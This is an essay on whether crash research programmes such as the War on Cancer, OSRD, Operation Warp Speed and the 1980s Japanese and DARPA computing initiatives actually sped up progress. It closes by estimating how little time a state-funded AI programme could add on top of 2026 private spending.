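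The advocates had some grounds for optimism. Before drug treatment, half of all children with acute leukaemia died within four months of diagnosis, and by about 1970 many clinics had raised median survival to three years. Lasker and her allies argued that patients could not wait for biologists to finish, and that doctors should at least apply what was already known. That was a good argument for treating more patients, but it gave little reason to expect a cure in five years. Congress, the cancer organisations and the scientific community would all benefit from a bigger budget, and Rettig notes that nobody in any of them publicly called the 1976 date absurd.

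No general cure had arrived by 1976, or by the Act's twentieth anniversary. Survival did improve, as figures from Rettig and from an anniversary speech published by the Cancer History Project show:

| Date | Patients alive five years after treatment |
|---|---|
| 1930 | fewer than 1 in 5 |
| Late 1940s | 1 in 4 |
| Late 1950s | 1 in 3 |
| 1970 | 40% |
| About 1991 | more than 50% |

Survival rose by about 15 percentage points in the two decades before the Act and by little more than 10 in the two decades after it, when the budget was much larger. The comparison is rough. Doctors may have dealt with the easier cancers first, which would make later gains slower. But earlier diagnosis can raise the figures without extending anyone's life. If doctors find a tumour three years sooner and the patient still dies on the same day, that patient is more likely to count as a five-year survivor.

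Death rates avoid this second problem, and for a long time they were discouraging. "Cancer Undefeated", a 1997 article by the statistician John Bailar and a colleague, found that the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, was 6 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1970. The Cancer Letter reported at the time that Bailar credited recent changes in the rate mostly to prevention and early detection, and wanted two-thirds of the National Cancer Institute's budget to go to prevention. The rate peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Better treatment has contributed to the fall, but so has the decline of smoking, which did not depend on any discovery made after 1971.

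Some of the research also proved useful in ways its planners had not intended. The institute had funded a large search for viruses that cause human leukaemia, but viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers. In 1976, however, scientists studying a chicken tumour virus found that its cancer-causing gene came from a normal gene in the bird's own cells. This discovery helped supply the missing biology and eventually led to drugs aimed at particular faulty genes. Research on the same family of viruses helped scientists identify HIV quickly in the 1980s. The first drug against HIV, AZT, was a failed cancer drug from 1964.

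The Act also paid for institutions. In Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016), Frederick Appelbaum considers the national network of cancer centres, which began with 15, the Act's most lasting result. These benefits are real, but they look like the results of funding a field in general. The War on Cancer failed as a mission with a deadline, though it probably brought some treatments forward by paying for biology that scientists needed anyway.

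### Nelson's question

Americans kept asking why a country that could land people on the Moon could not fix its poor city districts. Richard Nelson, whose hypothetical fighter aircraft showed the benefit of building extra prototypes, took up this question in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*. People who asked it usually implied that the government lacked the will, or that it should put better managers in charge of the cities.

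Nelson thought that landing on the Moon and improving poor districts were different kinds of problem. Few people lost anything important when NASA landed on the Moon, beyond their share of the taxes. In a poor district, people disagree about whether the main trouble is schools, jobs, housing or crime, and most remedies take money or power from somebody who can resist. It is also harder to learn what works. An engineer can test a rocket engine on a stand and find out why it failed, but when a school raises its pupils' marks, the cause may be a better method, an exceptional head teacher or different pupils. Another school that copies it often sees no improvement.

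In later articles Nelson put more emphasis on this uneven growth of know-how. This half of his answer seems more useful here because it also covers cancer. Everyone wanted cancer cured, and political support was plentiful, but researchers still didn't know what to build. With energy, the conflicts of interest mattered more.

### Wartime research beyond the bomb

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) gives defenders of the model a better precedent than Apollo for tackling problems chosen by need. Under Vannevar Bush, it ran the atomic bomb work alongside dozens of other wartime projects until the Army took over the bomb. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD spent $536 million, about a quarter of the cost of the Manhattan Project, through more than 2,500 contracts.

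Ideas usually came from meetings between officers who knew a military problem and civilian scientists who knew the relevant field. The scientists drafted a project and suggested who could do it, a committee voted at its weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. Laboratories often began work with only a letter, weeks or months before they had a contract. The contract stated the objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers. It might last only six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well.

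OSRD chose laboratories for speed and quality and accepted that this was unfair to other laboratories, so ten states received about 90 per cent of the money. After the research on a technology ended, OSRD staff also found manufacturers, and some of its scientists went to the front to teach soldiers how to use the new equipment.

Despite its breadth, this work does not prove that OSRD's model can handle any urgent problem, because Bush backed only projects that could help win the war already being fought. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. His deputy James Conant later wrote that the time for basic research is before a crisis. OSRD's scientists chose largely by readiness among wartime problems that its sponsors had already selected for their importance.

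By the time OSRD began work on penicillin, Alexander Fleming had reported its effect on bacteria in 1929 and researchers at Oxford had purified it by 1939, so the remaining problem was to make enough. OSRD pursued two routes: growing the mould in quantity and making the drug artificially. Chemists promised artificial penicillin within months but did not deliver it during the war. Growing the mould worked, and American firms went from making enough for about 40 patients a month in 1942 to enough for about 650,000 in June 1945, at about a million units per patient.

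Parallel approaches had a drawback here that Nelson's aircraft example leaves out. Some firms were reportedly slow to build fermentation plants because success with synthetic penicillin would have made those plants worthless. The government had to persuade them and help with materials and construction.

Malaria was at least as urgent and was putting whole divisions in hospital, but researchers had no obvious best drug to produce. They tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Their best find, chloroquine, became a major treatment after the war but came too late to help win it. Once researchers had shown that atabrine was safe, the army relied on that drug, which German chemists had developed before the war.

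OSRD's spending also had local effects that Apollo's apparently did not. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-started*, find that the spending created clusters of technology firms around the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs until at least the 1970s.

### Operation Warp Speed

The best recent evidence that the model can transfer is Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme that President Trump announced on 15 May 2020. It supported six vaccines of three different types, because nobody knew which type would work. It also paid for factories and doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines were safe and effective. A company would normally wait for the results, since a failed trial would leave it with a useless factory. The government carried that risk, so testing and production could overlap, as they had in the missile programmes.

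| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Chinese scientists release the virus's genome | January 2020 |
| Moderna gives its vaccine to the first volunteer | 16 March 2020 |
| The government announces Warp Speed | 15 May 2020 |
| Moderna and Pfizer begin their large final trials | 27 July 2020 |
| Regulators authorise the Pfizer vaccine | 11 December 2020 |
| Regulators authorise the Moderna vaccine | 18 December 2020 |

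A new vaccine usually takes about ten years to develop. The fastest before 2020 was probably the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took four. US regulators authorised the country's first COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

Two of the six vaccines were available by the end of 2020, a third followed in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022. The other two never reached the American public. A sponsor that had backed only one might have waited months longer or never got a vaccine at all. Backing several at once was worthwhile because each month of delay meant tens of thousands more deaths.

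The eleven months do not include a great deal of earlier work that the vaccines depended on. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, to get the body's cells to produce a harmless piece of the virus. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter the molecule so that it no longer set off a damaging immune reaction. Other researchers developed the tiny fat particles that carry messenger RNA into cells. By 2017, scientists working on MERS, a related disease, had found how to hold the key protein in the right shape. The Pentagon's DARPA, the successor to ARPA, had been supporting Moderna since 2013. By good luck, much of the science was ready when the government urgently needed a vaccine.

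The pandemic also made the trials faster. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease for researchers to compare those who got the vaccine with those who didn't. Pfizer planned to wait for 164 cases among more than 40,000 people, and because the virus was spreading so widely, it had 170 in under four months. If the disease had been rare, the same trial could have taken years, whatever the budget.

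The first American vaccine, Pfizer's, would probably have arrived at about the same date without Warp Speed. Pfizer accepted no development money from the programme, only an order for 100 million doses that depended on authorisation. Its German partner BioNTech, which designed the vaccine, had support from the German government. Warp Speed did more for Moderna and for the supply of doses, where the gain was more likely months than years. But it aimed to have 300 million doses by January 2021 and had delivered about 50 million by the end of that month. Like the Atlas programme, it was better at producing the first few quickly than at meeting its target for quantity.

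Money for an HIV vaccine has been plentiful, and the need has been as clear as it was for COVID-19. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later no regulator had licensed one. Most people recover from COVID-19, which showed researchers that the immune system could defeat the virus if a vaccine prepared it. The immune system almost never clears HIV, and the virus mutates so fast that antibodies against one strain often don't work against another.

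### Conditions for transfer

Gross and Sampat think OSRD's approach best suits acute crises, in which a problem will get out of control unless someone solves it soon. A crisis makes it easier to justify parallel projects and early factories, recruit the best people and get rival organisations to cooperate.

Gross and Sampat believe that COVID-19 needed something broader than Warp Speed. In an article for the London School of Economics, they point out that there was no equivalent programme for treatments, tests or safety in schools, and nobody to sort good studies from bad. This is a reasonable criticism, though a wider programme might have achieved less. Vaccines had a clear end point and one large buyer, while making schools safer had neither and would have brought back many of the difficulties that Nelson described.

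The model fits climate change less well. Nelson, David Mowery and Ben Martin argued in 2010 that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models for it, because any solution has to suit countless users around the world who already own power stations, cars and boilers. Gross and Sampat largely agree, though they think OSRD is a somewhat better guide because it had many goals and several customers, and often had to overcome inertia in the armed forces to get its inventions used. But those customers were all parts of government, whereas private firms and households would have to buy and install much of the technology for climate change.

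Gross and Sampat's account is limited as evidence because they rely partly on the memories of people who ran OSRD and who, as they acknowledge, had reasons to praise it. Nobody can compare the American war effort with one without OSRD, either. OSRD also filled an unusually large gap. In 1940 the federal government paid for almost no research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture, so a new agency with money could recruit thousands of scientists who were idle or working on other things. The United States now has nearly 300 active research universities and thousands of firms that do research. When many of them are already working on a problem, a similar agency can save less time.

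## State programmes for machine intelligence in the 1980s

In the 1980s Japan and the United States tried mission-driven funding for artificial intelligence (AI). Japan began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, and DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative a year later, partly to keep up with Japan. Both programmes had a stated goal, about ten years to reach it and a foreign rival, which makes them the closest historical tests of whether such funding works for AI. Neither produced the intelligent machines its sponsors had in mind. It is less clear whether a larger programme could have done so in the same decade.

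At the time, the most promising kind of AI seemed to be the expert system, a program that reasons from if-then rules its builders have gathered from human specialists. Writing the rules was slow. MYCIN, a medical program of the early 1970s, took 20 person-years to build and had only 475 rules, according to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the main history of the American programme. DARPA's planners thought much faster computers would make far larger expert systems practical.

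### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent three years preparing the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could store large amounts of knowledge and reason about it. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing* that automatic translation was a large part of the motive. The ministry also hoped to answer foreign critics who accused Japan of relying on imported ideas.

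Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. The ministry and private companies set up a small central institute, ICOT, to do the work, and Kazuhiro Fuchi led it. Japan therefore had a small team, a bold goal and funding for a decade, which is much of what admirers of crash programmes recommend.

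ICOT based the project on logic programming, while most American AI researchers used the language Lisp. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer supplies facts and rules, then asks a question, and the computer finds the steps to the answer. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. A hard question can create many branches to search, and separate processors can search them at the same time. ICOT therefore designed its computers and software together, around logic and parallel processing. A page from San José State University describes the hope that ICOT's operating systems would find out what users wanted and then do it.

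Specialists who reviewed the results in 1992 praised parts of them. Bibel, in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), thought ICOT had shown that logic could serve as a single, efficient framework for both hardware and software, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the planning the most valuable part, which is weak support for the ten years of work that followed. Some of the reviewers had close ties to the project. Evan Tick, for example, had spent a year at ICOT on an American grant, as he explains in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992). These reviewers were well placed to judge the research, but less so to judge demand for the computers.

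The New York Times reported in June 1992 that Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was "fizzling to a close". Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, said that critics had called him too reckless ten years earlier and now complained that he had not achieved his grand goals.

Ordinary processors had meanwhile become much faster. Their makers sold them in huge numbers and could afford a new design every year or two, while a specialised machine had few buyers to pay for its next version. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers design a logic machine to run ten times as fast as an ordinary computer, and that it takes four years to build. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they will be 6.3 times as fast as when the work began, so the finished machine will be only 1.6 times as fast as they are. It will lose that lead within another year. Buyers of an ordinary computer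 also got the software that other people had written for it.

### The American plan

Robert Kahn ran the DARPA computing office that Licklider had started in 1962. He thought that chips, computer designs and AI were all ready for large advances, and that together they might produce machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman describe how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, got him the money by linking the idea to President Reagan's military build-up and to the Japanese project, which alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA spent $1 billion on the initiative, on top of its ordinary computing research. The Japanese project proved much weaker than American officials had feared, as had the German bomb programme and the Soviet missile force.

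Cooper also insisted on three demonstration goals: a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. Each appealed to a different armed service, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* points out. Kahn thought research was too uncertain for such promises and, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, felt that making them was "something of a fool's errand". But Cooper needed them to persuade Washington.

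Kahn pictured the programme as a pyramid. Shared tools and services for researchers formed the base, with chips above them, then computer designs, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Better chips would go into parallel computers, which have many processors working at once. These would run expert systems and programs for vision, speech and language, on which the vehicle and the other two applications would depend. *ARPA and SCI* quotes a plan to go from expert systems with 2,000 rules, applied at 50 to 100 a second, to systems with 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second.

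### Results of the three demonstrations

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled box ten feet high. In May 1985 it followed a road near Denver for 1,016 metres at about 3.5 kilometres an hour. Its vision system steered for 870 metres, and the software relied on stored data for the rest. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle crossed open country on a route its own software had planned, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. That November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, with a top speed of 20, and steered round plastic dustbins at up to 8 kilometres an hour.

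The project had made real progress, but the vehicle was unreliable. Shadows, road repairs, low sun and dirt on the tarmac all caused errors, and its performance changed from day to day. The engineers had hoped for one program that could follow any road, but they ended up with several, including one that worked only on flat ground and another that failed on curves. The Army showed little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

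The Pilot's Associate was supposed to help a fighter pilot plan, assess threats and monitor the aircraft. Lockheed's version did very well in a demonstration in March 1988. DARPA, under political pressure to deliver products, then told the Air Force to avoid risk and build something it could soon install. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially a success, but Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, called the cockpit displays "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system had entered service by the end of the decade.

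The work on battle management went best. By 1987 an expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters could do work on ship readiness in 90 minutes that usually took the staff 15 hours. The Navy used it routinely. Its developers had installed early versions beside the real headquarters and improved them with the officers who would use them. The task was also narrower than driving, because the computer received data as reports rather than pictures of an unfamiliar road.

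### Why the layers did not connect

The plan required each layer of the pyramid to be ready when the next one needed it, but DARPA started them all at about the same time, and sometimes in reverse order. Martin Marietta won the vehicle contract in August 1984. MIT, which was to develop vision programs for parallel computers, received its contract a year later, and three other contractors received theirs in 1986. The vehicle's engineers therefore had to start with whatever they could buy.

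The missile programmes had saved time by overlapping steps, but Polaris's engineers could decide early how the parts would fit together. The vehicle's designers could not agree on which tasks belonged to vision and which to reasoning. Some thought the vision software should only find the road, while others wanted it to help make decisions. Their employers were also competing for the larger share of the work.

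Public demonstrations made the problem worse. DARPA added a demonstration six months before the first planned one, then a yearly preview. Martin Marietta could not risk a failure in front of the press, so it chose safe techniques that would pass the next test. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in 1987 that the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing methods. Cooper had expected the demonstrations to pull new technology out of the laboratories, but Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle project stifled it.

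Parallel approaches had a drawback here too. DARPA backed many research groups, each with its own programming languages and equipment, so a program from one laboratory often would not run in another, whereas the Manhattan Project's plants could pass uranium to each other. Martin Marietta's computers, for example, did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used. Carnegie Mellon, which had the job of combining the vision research, eventually found it easier to write the software it needed itself.

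The programme's leaders did not stay long enough to sort this out. Kahn and Cooper left in 1985, as did Lynn Conway, whom DARPA had hired to carry out the plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts in ten years to impose a management scheme on the programme.

The initiative's expert-system layer might have failed under any management. It needed a general tool that developers could adapt to many tasks, and two companies tried to build one without success. *ARPA and SCI* attributes the failure to how quickly the possible combinations of rules multiply. A system with 475 rules has about 113,000 pairs that might conflict or interact. A system with 30,000 rules, 63 times as many, has about 450 million pairs, 4,000 times as many. Most of these pairs don't interact, but somebody has to find the ones that do, and that takes knowledge that faster chips don't supply.

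### The logistics software

Defenders of the initiative often cite DART, a program that helped the military plan the movement of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. Claims that it repaid the investment vary in size. Roland and Shiman report the mildest, that DART justified everything the initiative spent on AI, without endorsing it. *ARPA and SCI* credits DART with saving more than the whole initiative cost. The review also quotes a 2002 article reporting a much larger claim by Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war, that DART repaid 30 years of the agency's investment in AI within a few months.

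The mildest version of the claim is believable. The AI part of the initiative cost only about $20 million a year in 1986 and 1987, and moving an army across the world is so expensive that a small improvement could save more than that. Supporting the larger claims would require an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost without DART, which none of these accounts gives. Reis also had an obvious interest in the answer. As *ARPA and SCI* notes, his claim could equally show how wasteful the earlier planning was, or how little DARPA had spent on AI.

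If DART did repay the money, that is evidence that the research was worth paying for. But DART was a planning tool for one kind of job, so it provides little evidence about whether the programme brought machine intelligence closer.

### Whether a larger programme could have worked

Some of the people involved blame a lack of money. In December 1985 Congress and the President agreed on automatic budget cuts, and DARPA's computing research suffered badly.

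| Fiscal year | Planned | Available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95m | $68m |
| 1986 | $150m | $104m |
| 1987 | $150m | $102m |
| 1988 | $150m | $132m |

Over these four years the initiative received about three-quarters of the funding its founders had planned, though part of the first shortfall came from moving some chip research to another agency. The vehicle and battle management projects did not get all the parallel computers they expected. Over the whole decade, the initiative cost only a twenty-fifth as much as Apollo, before allowing for inflation. If money was the main obstacle, a programme ten times as large would have come much closer to its goals.

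But the general expert-system tool failed even though DARPA's yearly spending on expert systems rose from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988. Japan's project also fell short, although it ran for its full decade. Limited funding is probably a better explanation for why Carnegie Mellon had one research vehicle instead of five than for why none of them could have driven reliably.

Others blame how the programmes were run. They argue that a larger programme run the same way would have failed at greater cost, while a better-run one of the same size might have succeeded. But Japan and the United States made opposite choices. Japan funded one approach at one small institute with steady leadership. By 1987 the United States had 153 projects at 91 institutions, and its managers kept leaving. Both countries missed the goal of machine intelligence, so management style is unlikely to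 have been the main reason. Better management would probably have produced a better vehicle rather than machine intelligence.

The explanation from computing power starts with DARPA's 1983 estimate that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Available computers managed 30 to 40 million, so they were too slow by a factor of 250 to 3,300. If computers small enough for a vehicle doubled in speed every two years, closing that gap would take 16 to 23 years, until between 1999 and 2006. Using ten times as many processors would save almost seven years if the work divided perfectly among them and the machines still fit in the vehicle. On these assumptions, a programme ten times as large might just have reached 10 billion instructions a second by the end of its decade.

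DARPA hoped that parallel computers would beat that pace, and in some respects they did. By 1988 an improved Connection Machine, a computer with about 65,000 simple processors, could sustain 2 to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems. Speech and language programs benefited from the faster machines. Vision programs gained the least, because the computers could process images but nobody had a reliable way to interpret them.

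Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought a lack of ideas was holding AI back. "If you don't have the idea," he said, "you can't create it by a crash program." He compared the search for AI to rowing to the Moon, which no number of oarsmen could do. Schwartz cut the AI budget and moved the programme towards fast general-purpose computers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon resented his dismissal of their progress in speech recognition and autonomous driving. They had some reason to, since both fields kept improving.

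The shortages of ideas and of computing power were probably connected. The methods that later transformed computer vision and speech recognition learn from many examples instead of following rules written by experts. Researchers in the 1980s lacked the computers and data to try these methods at the scale where they work best, so they had little way of knowing which ideas deserved funding. *ARPA and SCI* similarly concludes that AI lacked both enough computing power and methods that could have used it.

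A much larger programme in the 1980s would therefore probably have brought useful planning and speech software forward by a few years, and perhaps produced a better robotic vehicle. It probably would not have produced general machine intelligence, because its managers would have spent most of the extra money on bigger expert systems, which experts then believed in. They also could not easily have sped up hardware development. An IBM official told Schwartz that IBM had to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes, so a programme ten times as large would have roughly matched one firm's spending.

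### What mattered later

The initiative's planners paid little attention to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. Schwartz began funding research on them in the late 1980s, while cutting funding for expert systems. Carnegie Mellon used them in its second research vehicle, an adapted Army truck that reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. A later vehicle, a faculty member's Honda, ran on an ordinary notebook computer. Neither vehicle could do everything the 1983 plan had promised, but they suggest that better methods could replace much of the computing power the planners thought they needed. Neural networks came to dominate computer vision only after 2012, about 25 years after Schwartz began funding them.

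Autonomous driving took even longer. *ARPA and SCI* calls the vehicles of the 1980s direct ancestors of the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless cars that a team first completed in 2005. It also doubts that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, would exist without the race. Waymo began charging passengers in Arizona in 2018, 34 years after Martin Marietta won its contract. The early work trained people and kept research going, but it would not have satisfied a sponsor who wanted a vehicle by 1993.

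The lower layers of the pyramid produced useful results sooner. DARPA's funding helped show that computers with thousands of processors could work and find buyers, although Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt in 1994. The initiative also supported MOSIS, a service that let students and researchers submit chip designs and receive working chips within about two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS, which had no rival to beat and no deadline, handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year.

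Computer networking was largely missing from the initiative because Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's network research, kept it out in 1983 to avoid political attention. The National Science Foundation later took the lead in building the internet. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what might have happened if DARPA had put the money into networks instead of AI, since Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding. He needed so little money partly because governments had already paid for much of the network the web ran on.

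## How much time a state AI programme could save now

Even in the 1980s, a single computer company could outspend the Strategic Computing Initiative. By 2026 the gap between private and state spending had grown much wider. A government that wants to bring AI forward now would add its money to an industry that already spends more than Apollo did.

### Private spending and Apollo's

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of American national income in their peak years. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculate that the same share of today's economy is about $122 billion a year. They put NASA's total spending at Apollo's peak at 0.8 per cent, which is equivalent to $244 billion today.

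*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what four American firms expect to spend in 2026 on capital goods, such as buildings and computers: Amazon about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

| Spending in one year | In today's economy | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, at its peak | $122bn | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, at Apollo's peak | $244bn | 0.8% |
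| The four firms, 2026 | $720–740bn | about 2.4% |

The last percentage uses the GDP implied by Berg and Ho's 2025 figures, so the true share for 2026 is probably slightly lower. It is still between five and six times the peak share of either programme. In the third quarter alone, the four firms spent more than $210 billion, about two-thirds of Apollo's total cost in 2025 dollars. Including a fifth firm raises the year's total to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

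The comparison favours the firms in some ways. They build all over the world, while NASA spent most of its money at home. They also buy things that have little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, only $51.1 billion went to its cloud computing business. The money pays for equipment and buildings rather than research, though so did most of the Manhattan Project's. Google said that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking equipment and 35 per cent on data centres. Many of those servers will run models for customers rather than train new ones.

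These caveats narrow the gap but don't close it. Even if only a sixth of the four firms' spending went to AI in the United States, that sixth would still match Apollo's peak share of the economy. The fraction is almost certainly higher, since International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that most of the spending is going to AI.

### What an extra sum can buy

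Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model, gives a rough way to turn money into time. Suppose the training compute of the largest models grows by a factor g each year. After t years it is g^t times as large. A sponsor who multiplies it by k today therefore gets the amount that would otherwise have arrived when g^t = k, which means that

time saved = ln k / ln g (in years).

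If compute grows fivefold a year, having ten times the compute saves ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 years, and having twenty-five times the compute saves two years. The table applies this formula to several possible state actions, on the simple assumption that compute rises in proportion to spending. The first three rows compare the state's money with $730 billion of private spending.

| What the state does | k | Saved at fourfold growth | Saved at fivefold growth |
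|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $122bn a year (Apollo's share) | 1.17 | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |
| Adds $244bn a year (NASA's share) | 1.33 | 2.5 months | 2.1 months |
| Doubles the total | 2 | 6 months | 5 months |
| Raises compute tenfold | 10 | 20 months | 17 months |
| Raises compute twenty-five-fold | 25 | 28 months | 24 months |

A new Apollo programme, on top of what the firms already spend, would therefore save little more than a month. Raising the firms' total spending tenfold would bring it to $7.3 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of the American economy, and no government will pay that. The logarithm in the formula makes the trade-off between time and cost steeper than usual, because when compute is already growing fivefold a year, each further year saved requires another fivefold increase.

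A state programme would also save less time if its budget stays fixed while the firms' budgets grow. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, an increase of about $270 billion. That increase alone would be a larger share of the economy than NASA's budget was at its peak. If the firms do spend that much, a state programme with Apollo's share of the economy would save less than a month.

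Extra compute would bring AI's abilities forward by less time than it brings compute forward, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. Suppose, as an invented figure, that better methods made each calculation three times as useful every year. Effective compute would then grow fifteenfold a year instead of fivefold, and ten times the compute would bring a given ability forward by ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about ten months, instead of seventeen.

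### Epoch AI's two-year estimate

In July 2025 Berg and Ho reached a much larger figure, estimating that an American national project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of schedule. That would be 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times that of the largest model they knew of. They assumed ample money and political support, and were neither recommending nor predicting such a project.

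The available computing power was estimated in two ways. In the first, the state spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware, and each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing speed every year. If the project used all its chips for one training run of 100 days, at 40 per cent of their top speed, it would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 calculations. In the second, sales by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, continue on their current trend, and the project takes over most of the chips in the country. That gives the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and about 3 × 10^29 calculations. The headline figure lies between the two results.

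The formula reproduces their estimate. In mid-2025 the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 3, had used about 4 × 10^26 calculations. At Epoch's usual rate of fourfold growth a year, the largest run at the end of 2027 would use about 1.3 × 10^28. The national project's run would be about 16 times as large, which is equal to two years of growth at that rate (ln 16 / ln 4 = 2).

The second method involves no more spending than the private trend. Berg and Ho expected American companies to buy an average of about $230 billion of hardware a year anyway, which was close to NASA's share of the economy. They estimate that pooling all the chips under one organisation would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring scaling forward by about a year. By the same formula, most of the second year gained must come from devoting a much larger share of the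 chips to a single run than any company does now.

Private building since then has reduced what a state budget could add. A rough guess is that the four firms will spend about $425 billion on servers and networking in 2026, nearly twice the yearly hardware spending in Berg and Ho's estimate. This excludes Amazon's spending outside its cloud business and assumes that servers and networking make up the same share of the remaining spending as they do of Google's. The figure is worldwide and includes equipment for ordinary cloud services, but it suggests that companies may already be buying hardware on the scale that Berg and Ho imagined for a national project.

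Pooling the four firms' computers would still save time. Amazon accounts for about 30 per cent of their planned spending, so the pool would be about 3.3 times as large as Amazon's part. At fivefold annual growth, that would save about nine months. But the state would have to take the computers away from paying customers, whose payments help to fund the next round of building, and from laboratories trying other approaches. If the largest run used the wrong method, fewer rivals would be left to try another.

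The private baseline could also fall. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* cites a Reuters analysis which found that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle had capital spending of $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash that their businesses generated. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that four of these firms lost $900 billion in market value on the day after their autumn results.

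PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, but none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed that summer planned to cut their AI budgets. A state programme would be worth more in a slump than in a boom, though if the four firms halved their spending, a programme funded at Apollo's share of GDP would replace only a third of the lost money.

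### Limits that money lifts slowly

In October, Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. It had the money but couldn't spend it on time. Meta had earlier raised its own forecast, partly because it expected to pay more for components as chip and memory prices rose. Only a few companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and a new memory factory takes years to build. When supply is this tight, part of any extra budget goes into higher prices.

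Even so, supply is growing quickly. Oracle said it delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to customers in its latest quarter, almost three times as many as in the previous quarter. But buyers have reserved much of the future output. Google alone had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, covering computing capacity, inventory and energy.

A government could get chips ahead of other buyers. Berg and Ho point to the Defense Production Act, which lets the American government put its own orders first and which officials invoked more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority. But if factories can't make more chips that year, the state's project gains only what other buyers lose. This may suit a government that wants to control the leading model, but it does less to bring the technology as a whole forward.

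Power is cheap compared with chips, but it can take longer to supply. Berg and Ho estimate that their 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They put the cost of enough gas plants at about $8 billion, compared with hundreds of billions for hardware. An earlier Epoch study found that power stations of more than 3 gigawatts take around five years to build. Berg and Ho think a national project could avoid this delay by claiming plants that companies were already planning, since 8.8 gigawatts of new gas capacity was due in 2027.

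Their estimate of the power needed may be too low. They assume a utilisation of 0.4, which is also their figure for the share of top speed that the chips reach. If they scaled the power down by that fraction, they underestimated it substantially, because a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power. If the power needed were twice their estimate, it would exceed all the new gas capacity they counted for 2027.

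The supply of skilled people is another limit. The engineers who have run the largest training jobs already work for the companies, so a state project would have to hire them away or work through their employers, and neither would increase the number of such engineers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed much more human effort than expected, which Berg and Ho partly attribute to the difficulty of working at a new scale.

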